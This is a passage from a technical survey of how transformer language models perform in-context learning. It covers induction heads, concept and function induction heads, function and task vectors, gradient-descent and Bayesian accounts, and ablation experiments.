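B followed the first A, and C followed the first B, so the relevant weights are 0.80 and 0.60. The score is their average, 0.70. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.225 here, but only about 0.0007 with $N = 1{,}000$, so a long sequence makes it much easier to tell induction heads from other heads.

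The induction score measures where a head attends but not what it does with the information. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but made the attended token less likely. These heads would get a high induction score even though they aren't induction heads.

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested how well the simple circuit describes real heads. In two-layer models, he replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealized one and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss survived. For the previous-token head, 99 percent survived. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches (or to the first token) preserved about 65 percent, and also matching on the two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 percent.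 The remaining quarter comes from something else, possibly less exact matches.

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) looked for the circuit in larger models without choosing a behaviour in advance. For every pair of heads, Wang calculated from the weights how closely the directions one head writes to match those the other reads from. The strongest connections included the known induction circuits. One group of closely connected heads contained all five known induction heads and some others. Disabling the whole group removed 94.7 percent of the model's in-context copying, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the induction heads alone. Deleting two dimensions of the residual stream removed 82 to 96 percent of copying in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest of those models has 768 dimensions, so the circuit appears to depend on a very small part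 of the stream.

### The case for a general mechanism

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as the fall in loss over the course of a text, so this is a much bigger claim than that the heads copy repeated text. They studied 34 transformers and offered six arguments, which vary a lot in strength.

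Their first argument was that induction heads formed at the same time as the token-loss difference jumped. In models with more than one layer, both happened after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed about the same. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training loss. The one-layer model had neither induction heads nor the jump.

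Copying would also explain how the models' predictions changed. On the Harry Potter passage, the models became better at completing later mentions of the Dursleys but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Timing alone can't establish a cause, so they also changed the architecture. They gave each head an adjustable mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's key:

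$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the model learns in training, and $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. This change lets a single head do what normally also requires a previous-token head. One-layer models with it did show the jump, and two-layer models showed the jump earlier than usual.

The third argument used ablation, disabling attention heads one at a time in small models without MLPs. Induction heads were responsible for almost all of the token-loss difference, while disabling most other heads increased it. Olsson and colleagues suggest this increase occurs because some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or context. If an ablation damages the model's general knowledge, context makes more of a difference, so the measure rises even though the model has become worse overall. They had no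 ablations for their large models, partly because the computation required grows faster than model size.

The other three arguments were less direct. Some induction heads in a large model also did more abstract tasks. The mechanism in small models should help in general, since searching for a similar earlier case works better with more text to search. The measurements looked similar in small and large models, so the simplest explanation was that both used the same mechanism.

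Olsson and colleagues rated each argument themselves. These are their ratings for the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, no MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous appearance in training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changed architecture | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
| Examples of abstract behaviour | None | None | Plausibility only |
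| Understanding of the mechanism | Weak | None | None |
| Similarity of small and large models | None | None | Analogy only |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence higher for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning. It rates that evidence as strong for small models, both attention-only and with MLPs, and medium for large ones.

For large models, then, the bigger claim depends mostly on timing, which has another possible explanation. The jump may happen when a model learns to combine heads in different layers, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at the same time. Large models have more heads, so more of these other mechanisms could form. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most compelling rival explanation.

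The mechanism may change after the jump even if the token-loss difference stays constant. Models keep getting better at predicting the 50th token, so the same further gain by the 500th may become harder to achieve and require new mechanisms. The argument is therefore stronger for the moment of the jump than for a fully trained model. The measurements behind the ratings all concern the falling loss, so they don't show whether few-shot accuracy depends on the same heads.

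### Matching by similarity

Olsson and colleagues conjectured that induction heads in large models also complete patterns approximately, which would explain how a copying head could do so much. If A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B, such a head would promote B after the sequence A\* B\* … A. The circuit would stay the same, but its queries and keys would compare properties more abstract than token identity.

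"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives three examples of induction heads from a model with 13 billion parameters. All three had prefix-matching scores between 0.75 and 0.94 on random tokens. One copied repeated text. Another attended to the corresponding word in an earlier sentence when the model was translating between English, French and German. Its copying score was only 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it didn't always raise the probability of the right word directly. A possible explanation in the paper is that later layers process its output further.

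The third head handled a small classification task. Each line of the prompt had a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a digit for the combination:

> June grape: 1; blue pear: 3; July bird: 0; purple frog: 2

On problems like this, the head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, compared with the roughly 25 percent expected if attention were spread evenly over four equally common categories. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current line but belonged to a different category.

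These examples show that one head can do both exact and approximate matching, but three heads are little evidence of how common this is or how much it matters. The classification example is still retrieval, since the head copies a digit from an earlier line, though with a more abstract similarity measure.

### Copying whole words

Many words consist of several tokens, which makes them hard to copy with a head that copies one token at a time. "Windowpane", for example, can be split into "window", "p" and "ane". Translation is even harder because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens.

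Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy the meaning of a whole word or name. They call these *concept induction heads* and call ordinary induction heads *token induction heads*. The term "dual-route" comes from the psychology of reading, which distinguishes sounding out a word from recognizing its meaning directly. People who can no longer sound out words because of brain damage can make errors such as reading "canary" as "parrot".

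Feucht and colleagues used activation patching to find concept heads. Suppose a prompt contains some random tokens followed by "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The same random tokens then appear again, followed by "w". In the corrupted version, other random tokens replace the whole first half, including "waxwing". The researchers took one head's output from the normal prompt, at the position just before the second "w", and patched it into the corrupted prompt. They then measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" at the next step.

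At the patched position, the next token is "w", so a token induction head would pass on "w". A head that makes "ax" more likely is already carrying information about a later part of the word. Averaged over a set $C$ of 1,024 multi-token names and other subjects, the score of head $h$ is

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big],$$

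where $c_2$ is the second token of $c$. The token-copying score uses random tokens instead of a name and measures the probability of the first one:

$$\text{TokenCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[P(r_1 \mid h \text{ patched}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big].$$

To test whether concept heads just copy several tokens at once, Feucht and colleagues measured each head's effect on the second of several *random* tokens. The largest effects were at most a third the size of those for real names, so the heads seem to respond to meaningful units.

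In all four models tested, the two scores were either negatively correlated or uncorrelated, and few heads ranked highly on both. However, single heads have tiny effects on later tokens. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next head did. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but they don't show that the heads matter much to the model.

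Token heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept heads attend to the end of the next word. Before copying "windowpane", for example, token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". This is consistent with earlier research, which found that models tend to collect information about a word at its last token. In Llama-2-7B, the token-copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept-copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the end of the word. A few heads did both.

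### Removing each route

Feucht and colleagues then tested what the model needs each kind of head for. Their prompts had a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with the matching translations, synonyms, antonyms or copies. The second list stopped at its tenth entry, which the model had to fill in. They used 1,024 prompts for each task and replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with their averages on unrelated text. In Llama-2-7B, the results were:

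| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Changing words to upper case | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation | Little effect | Large drop |
| Synonyms and antonyms | Little effect | Large drop |

Each ablation spared the tasks that the other damaged, which is much better evidence for two routes than the small patching scores. If one set of heads were simply more important, removing it would do more damage on every task. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because one route can replace the other.

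Translating "pommes de terre" as "potatoes" is not strictly in-context retrieval, because the English word isn't in the prompt. Concept heads retrieve the phrase's meaning, but they don't determine that the task is to translate it, and the model still has to express it in the right language. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one. The model then tended to produce the word from the first prompt, but in Chinese. Patching function vector heads, which carry information about the task, could instead change the output language without changing the meaning.

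When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7B and asked it to copy a sentence, the model paraphrased the sentence instead. The original describes rereading one's comments on a poet's lines "not without pleasure". The altered model left out that phrase and changed the word order, but kept most of the rest. Llama-3-8B, also with token induction heads removed, was given a short Python loop that selects every other item from a list and wrote a one-line version that does the same thing. The other models' versions of the code were not equivalent to the original. These are individual examples, and they depended on the number of heads removed. Removing 32 was enough to disrupt exact copying without stopping the model from copying altogether.

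The two routes are less distinct in some models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also reduced performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Its paraphrases were much poorer too, although it copied more faithfully when only 16 heads were removed and it was given more of the sentence to start from. Feucht and colleagues had no good explanation, but suggested that the routes may not have fully separated because Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also impaired nonsense copying. Some of its concept heads had scored highly on token copying earlier in training, so they may have developed from token heads.

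The separation is also weaker for single-token words than for words of two or three tokens. When Llama-2-7B translated single-token French words, removing concept heads did less damage than it did for longer words. Token heads may be able to help with single-token words because the next token and the end of the next word are the same position.

### Recalling items in order

A random list has to be copied in order, whereas a paraphrase can reorder a text and keep its meaning. Bajaj and colleagues tested how far copying in order depends on induction heads, using an experiment modelled on studies of human memory. They put 500 common English words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle of the list. The model's next-word prediction shows which part of the list it retrieves in response to the repeated word. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders so that associations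 such as "blue" and "sky" would cancel out.

People who have just recalled one item from a list tend to recall its neighbours next, on either side. In five of the eight models tested, by contrast, the next-word probability peaked sharply at the word that originally came next, with no similar rise for the other neighbours. Both versions of Llama-3.1-8B had almost no peak, and the base version of Mistral-7B gave more probability to repeating the same word. One repeated word is weak evidence that a whole list is starting again, and even the highest peak, in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, was only about 7 percent.

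Disabling the 100 heads with the highest induction scores lowered Gemma's peak from 7.1 to 0.2 percent. Disabling 100 random heads from outside the top 300 raised the peak in most models but lowered it to 0.5 percent in base Gemma, so the damage in that model was not specific to induction heads.

In a second experiment, the prompt made the task explicit. It contained lists of 14 random letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy the last list itself. Only Llama and Qwen learned to do this reliably. The table shows how often, after recalling one letter, they correctly continued with the next:

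| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The results with 50 heads removed are good evidence that ordered copying depends on induction heads, especially in the instruction-tuned models. With 100 removed, removing random heads was often almost as harmful as removing induction heads, and in one case more harmful, so those results are weaker evidence about induction heads in particular. The result for base Llama with 25 heads removed is also less clear, because removing random heads did slightly more damage than removing induction heads (0.46 compared with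 0.54). Bajaj and colleagues found that most heads in these models had similar induction scores, so ranking heads by score may not cleanly separate induction heads from the rest.

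## How a model represents a function shown by examples

Copying can't produce "Lima" in the capitals prompt, so the examples must influence the prediction in some other way. If the model represents the task as naming capitals, its activations at the last arrow should encode that task. Inserting those activations into another prompt should then make the model name capitals there too. Two research groups tested this in 2023.

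### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues began with a crude version of the test in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They averaged the residual-stream vector at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word presented without examples. The model gave the opposite of the word 24.3 percent of the time.

They got much better results by finding the attention heads that carry the information:

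1. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token, over prompts that the model answered correctly.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
4. They added together the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the *function vector* for the task.
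5. They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without examples.

The average effect in step 3 is a head's *FV score*. If $\bar a_h^t$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$, $T$ is the set of tasks and $\tilde P_t$ is the set of shuffled prompts for task $t$, then

$$\text{FV}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|} \sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} \Big[P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)\Big], \qquad v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^t,$$

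where $y$ is the correct answer, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of top-scoring heads and $v_t$ is the function vector. For example, a head that raises the probability of "Lima" from 0.10 to 0.16 on one shuffled prompt contributes 0.06 to the average. Since the score averages over all tasks, the same heads supply the vector for every task, and only their outputs differ. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* uses 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. A later method, in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), avoids the patching search by ranking heads on how far their output for a task departs from what is usual for them on ordinary text.

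The table shows accuracy averaged over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten examples. So for GPT-J, the vector alone recovers a little more than half of what the examples achieved. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J scored 46.1 percent and Llama 2 70B scored 74.2 percent with the vectors and no examples.

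The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English–French vector it writes "tous les jours".

### What the vectors contain

Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector only makes a certain set of words more likely. When they converted the capitals vector directly into word probabilities, the top five words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They built artificial vectors that matched only the top 100 words of each original. With these vectors, accuracy without examples fell from 83.2 to 58.1 percent for capitals and from 48.2 to 4.8 percent for antonyms. Making the likely answers more probable is therefore enough to keep much of the accuracy for capitals but very little for antonyms, where almost any word could be the answer.

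Some vectors also combine by addition. Given a list of countries, a model can copy the first item, copy the last item or name the first item's capital. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "capital of the first", added "copy the last" and subtracted "copy the first". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when given ten examples of that task. This suggests that the model can represent which word to select separately from what to do with it. The same method mostly failed for translating the last item into French, where accuracy was 6 percent, compared with 45 percent from examples.

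Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model first turns the examples into a description of the task and then applies that description to the query. They used the whole residual stream at one position rather than selected heads. They gave the model examples followed by an unrelated dummy query, so that the real query could not affect the description, and saved the vector at the last arrow in an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on only the real query and an arrow, replacing the arrow's vector in that layer with the saved *task vector*.

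Using the vector in place of examples kept about 80 to 90 percent of few-shot accuracy across 18 tasks and seven models. Without the vector or any examples, the models reached only 10 to 20 percent. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense but the vector came from a task of adding "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95 percent of the time.

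*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that function vectors and task vectors extract similar information, which is mostly active at the token just before an answer. In the same experiments, however, function vectors did not get Gemma 3 models to do a task when given no examples.

These results are evidence of task recognition. The same capitals vector works for many countries, so the capitals must come from the model's weights rather than from the vector. Adding function vectors in late layers has much less effect, which suggests that later layers have to carry out the task once the vector has identified it. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a procedure rather than performing it. Nearly all of these tasks very likely appeared in the models' training data, so the experiments don't show whether a model could represent a function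 absent from that data, or how it would do so.

### Learning a linear function from examples

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, studied task learning in a transformer with 9.5 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on numerical examples alone. For each prompt they drew a new list $w$ of 20 random weights. The prompt contained pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ was a list of 20 random numbers and

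$$y_i = w \cdot x_i.$$

The model had to predict $y$ for a new $x$ without being told $w$.

Garg and colleagues divided the squared error by 20, so a model that always answered zero would score about 1. Their transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function and the best possible method here, reaches zero error at 20 examples because 20 equations determine 20 unknown weights. Averaging the labels of the nearest examples, a form of retrieval, did far worse than the transformer.

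Memorizing the 32 million random weight lists used in training wouldn't explain the model's success, because choosing the best of them for each prompt would still give an error of about 0.2. In another run, Garg and colleagues trained the model on only 10,000 different weight lists. The best of these would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the model did about as well as before.

This is clear evidence of task learning, but only of a narrow kind. Each test function was new, but the model had trained only on linear functions. Garg and colleagues also trained similar models on decision trees and small neural networks, again with test functions from the same family as the training ones. These tests don't measure how such models handle functions outside their training family.

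### Attention as gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a procedure that could produce these results. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network: measure the error, then change each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Their idea is that a transformer does this to a small internal model while it processes the prompt, with its own weights unchanged.

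Suppose the internal model predicts $Wx$. With $N$ examples, its loss and the change in $W$ from one step are

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert y_i - W x_i \rVert^2, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - W x_i)\, x_i^\top,$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Take the doubling examples 1→2, 2→4 and 3→6, with the query 5. In one dimension $W$ is a single number $w$, and the correct value is 2. Starting from $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the first step gives

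$$\Delta w = \frac{0.1}{3}\,(2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2 + 6 \cdot 3) = \frac{0.1}{3} \cdot 28 \approx 0.93,$$

so the prediction for 5 is about 4.7. After a second step $w$ is about 1.43 and the prediction is 7.2. After ten steps the prediction is 9.98.

An attention head can make the same calculation. The prediction after one step from zero is

$$\hat y = \Delta w \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i\, x),$$

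which has the form of attention, with $x$ as the query, each $x_i$ as a key and each $y_i$ as a value. For the query 5, the match scores are 5, 10 and 15. The weighted sum is $2 \cdot 5 + 4 \cdot 10 + 6 \cdot 15 = 140$, and multiplying by $0.1/3$ gives 4.7 again.

This head has no softmax, so its weights don't have to add up to one. It can therefore output more than 6, the maximum here for a head that averages stored labels. With $\eta = 3/14$, it outputs exactly 10.

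Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of this simplified attention can perform one step of gradient descent. When they trained such a layer on regression problems with ten examples each, its predictions matched those of gradient descent almost perfectly. Models with more layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also corrected for the curvature of the loss. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers trained on this problem learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature to choose each step. In the doubling example, the curvature is $14/3$. Dividing the gradient by it is the same as setting $\eta = 3/14$, which gets to $w = 2$ in one step.

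If language models work this way, they should be able to learn new functions from a prompt, and their predictions should resemble those of a model trained on the same examples. The order of the examples should not matter, because each step averages over all of them.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that the supporting experiments trained models directly on sequences of input–output pairs, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The proof also relies on hand-built weights. At the width of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the query and key matrices would have to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. These are good reasons to doubt that LLaMA uses this exact construction, but it could still implement gradient descent in another way.

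Shen and colleagues' argument from the order of the examples is harder to rebut. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news-classification task in ten orders, and its predictions varied in a way that gradient descent's did not. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis for real language models. Von Oswald and colleagues had expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

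The same mathematics may explain a limit of task vectors. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that a task vector acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt. If the blended pair is $(\bar x, \bar y)$, one step of gradient descent from zero gives a $W$ proportional to $\bar y\, \bar x^\top$, and so

$$W x \;\propto\; (\bar x \cdot x)\,\bar y.$$

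Every output is then a multiple of the same vector $\bar y$. Dong and colleagues built tasks with one-to-one mappings that no predictor of this form can solve, and found that task vectors failed on them in real language models. Adding several task vectors to a few-shot prompt improved results on a range of tasks. One blended example may be enough for a model to identify a familiar task such as naming capitals, which would explain why task vectors work well on such tasks.

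### Inference over concepts from training

The Bayesian formula for task recognition comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept that shapes the whole document. For example, a biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. It can make the same inference from a list of names and nationalities, even though real biographies aren't written as lists like this.

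Let $S_n$ be a prompt with $n$ examples, $x$ the query, $\theta$ a concept and $\theta^*$ the concept behind the examples. The prediction is

$$p(y \mid S_n, x) \;\propto\; \int p(y \mid S_n, x, \theta)\; e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}\; p(\theta)\, d\theta, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(S_n, x \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x \mid \theta^*)}.$$

The exponential is the prompt's probability under each concept divided by its probability under the right concept, $\theta^*$, so it equals 1 for $\theta^*$. If another concept makes each example half as probable as $\theta^*$ does, its factor after ten examples is $1/1024$, and it has almost no influence on the prediction. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction approaches the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided that the concepts differ enough to outweigh the unnatural jumps between examples.

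The proof also assumes that $\theta^*$ is one of the concepts from training. Xie and colleagues tested the account on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy improved with more examples and longer ones, and in one setting it rose from 60 to 85 percent as the transformer grew from 4 to 16 layers. When the prompts came from five new concepts, in-context learning failed. In this form, the account predicts that models can use examples to recognize tasks from training but not to learn new ones.

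A richer set of concepts would remove that restriction. If the set consists of every linear function that Garg and colleagues could have drawn, exact Bayesian inference gives the same predictions as least squares. The low errors in their experiments are therefore consistent with both a Bayesian account and an account in which the model runs a good fitting algorithm.

The main objection comes from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. Suppose a model has seen the results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial, and predicts the chance that another patient will recover. Now let it make up results for 49 more patients from its own predictions, add them to the prompt and predict the last patient. Averaged over many repetitions, the prediction should stay the same, because the invented patients supply no new information:

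$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}).$$

This is the *martingale property*, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The property held over short continuations, but predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian inference requires.

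These results rule out exact Bayesian inference in the settings tested, though an approximation could still help predict what models do. Even the small transformer that Xie and colleagues trained on their artificial documents varied in accuracy by 10 to 40 percent when they reordered the same four examples, so sensitivity to order is a problem for both accounts.

### Letters that change meaning

These regression experiments used numbers, but *In-Context Algebra* uses letters whose meanings change with every sequence, so a model cannot store what "dp" equals. Todd and colleagues trained a small, four-layer transformer on sequences of 200 equations from groups with up to ten elements. It was also nearly perfect on groups of eight elements that they had left out of training.

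One attention head did most of the copying. When Todd and colleagues patched its output from a prompt that contained the queried equation into one that didn't, the probability of the right letter rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head copied from the mirror image of an equation, with an effect of 0.48. More than 97 percent of the time, it promoted the letter it attended to, even when that letter was wrong.

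When copying was impossible, the model used other mechanisms. One recognizes the *identity element*, the letter that leaves the other letter unchanged, as the number one does in multiplication. A head promotes both letters in the query, and the copying head suppresses the identity, so the other letter becomes the answer. The copying head therefore contributes to retrieval on some prompts and to inference on others.

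The model can also work by elimination. Suppose the query is "pe =" and the prompt contains these equations:

> pf = p, pp = e, pn = f, ee = n, ae = f

The letters that belong with p and e are p, e, f, a and n. In a group, multiplying p by different elements gives different results, so the first three equations rule out p, e and f. For the same reason, "ee = n" rules out n, leaving only a. Todd and colleagues found a part of the last layer's attention output that represents which letters belong together. When they swapped this part between prompts, the model gave the predicted answer 99.8 percent of the time.

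On prompts where copying was impossible, recognizing the identity could solve 28.7 percent of queries, and elimination another 39.1 percent. Chaining equations could solve a further 16.9 percent, but the model was only about 60 percent accurate on prompts designed to test this. The model learned to copy before it mastered either identity recognition or elimination. This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn both to retrieve answers and to infer ones it can't look up, although this one was trained only on algebra.

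### Off-by-one addition

Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is harder to interpret, because nobody can check everything they have read. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, chose a task that is at least very rare in such text:

> 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=

The expected answer is 7. The experiment tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It ruled out copying by never repeating an earlier answer as the correct one. All six learned the pattern to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

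Ye and colleagues traced the mechanism in Gemma-2 9B with path patching, a form of activation patching that follows one component's effect on another. They propose that it works as follows:

1. At each "=" sign in the examples, the model prepares the ordinary sum, such as 2 for "1+1=".
2. At the answer that follows, heads that attend to the previous token register the difference between the expected 2 and the actual 3.
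3. At the final "=" sign, *function induction heads* attend to the earlier answers, pick up this difference and add "+1" to the prediction.
4. Heads in the last two layers combine the information into the final answer.

The circuit has the same layout as the one for copying tokens, but it passes on a change to make instead of a token. To test it, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs on ordinary addition. Accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86 percent to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

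The outputs of nine heads together add one, with each head contributing only part of the function. For an input $x$, one head promotes $x+1$, another suppresses $x$ and a third promotes all digits larger than $x$. In Llama 2 7B, these function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the heads that supply function vectors are all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that the later heads do a similar job to the earlier ones when a task has a second step.

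Both addition and adding one are familiar from training, and only the combination is likely to be new, so the result is weaker evidence of task learning than the algebra experiments provide. It does show that a language model can work out from examples how a task differs from the usual one and adjust its answer.

The same six heads also contribute to shifting letters along the alphabet, shifting the answers to multiple-choice questions and adding in base 8. In base 8, 25+16 is 43 rather than 41, so adding 2 to the ordinary sum gives the right answer, while 60+16 is 76 in both bases and needs no change. This task shows the limits of the mechanism, because Gemma learned the adjustment but not the rule for when to apply it. With 32 examples, it correctly left the sum unchanged in 93 percent of the cases that needed no change, but it made the right change in just 14 percent of the cases where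 only the last digit needed changing.

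## Whether function inference depends on induction heads

Induction heads explain how a model can continue a repeated string of random words. Whether they also help it work out that a list of pairs is about capital cities is a separate question. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. Disabling induction heads in a trained model damages its in-context learning.
2. Induction heads form at the point in training when in-context learning suddenly improves.
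3. Some induction heads match by meaning as well as by exact token, so they can do more than repeat text.

If all three hold, induction heads might underlie in-context learning in general, including function inference. But this follows only if "in-context learning" means the same thing throughout. Olsson and colleagues measured it by the fall in loss on ordinary text, not by few-shot accuracy.

"Depends on" can also mean two things. A trained model might use induction heads whenever it infers a function. Or a model might have to form induction heads during training before it can learn to infer functions, even if it no longer uses them afterwards. To test the second possibility, researchers have to change the training, because disabling heads in a finished model can't show what the model needed while it was learning.

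### Removing induction heads from trained models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested how removing induction heads affects few-shot tasks rather than the falling loss. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 percent with their averages. That is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

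Most of their tasks used meaningless labels. In one, the model saw strings of letters such as "X H X H", labelled "Foo" because two letters repeat, and random strings such as "Z E W F", labelled "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". With ten examples, Llama-3-8B had the following accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent:

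| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repeated letter (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Mirrored letters (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word categories (grape shark) | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

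InternLM2-20B showed the same pattern, with smaller drops. Removing the 1 percent of its heads with the highest induction scores lowered performance on the letter tasks by 15 to 18 points, while removing random heads lowered it by less than 2.

These are large effects, but the letter tasks are a poor test of function inference. Each one requires the model to detect whether letters repeat within a string, and induction heads detect repeated tokens. The model may have needed these heads to recognize the pattern in the query, even if it used other heads to learn from the examples what "Foo" meant. The word-category task avoids this problem. On that task, the smaller ablation lowered performance by only 3 points with ten examples, but by 11 with five. The larger ablation still lowered it by 30 points or more.

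Crosbie and Shutova also measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary classification tasks. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing the 1 percent of Llama's heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 64 percent of this improvement, while removing random heads eliminated 12 percent. On film reviews, removing the high-scoring heads eliminated 113 percent, so the model did slightly worse with examples than without. On hate-speech detection, the effect did not clearly differ from that of removing random heads.

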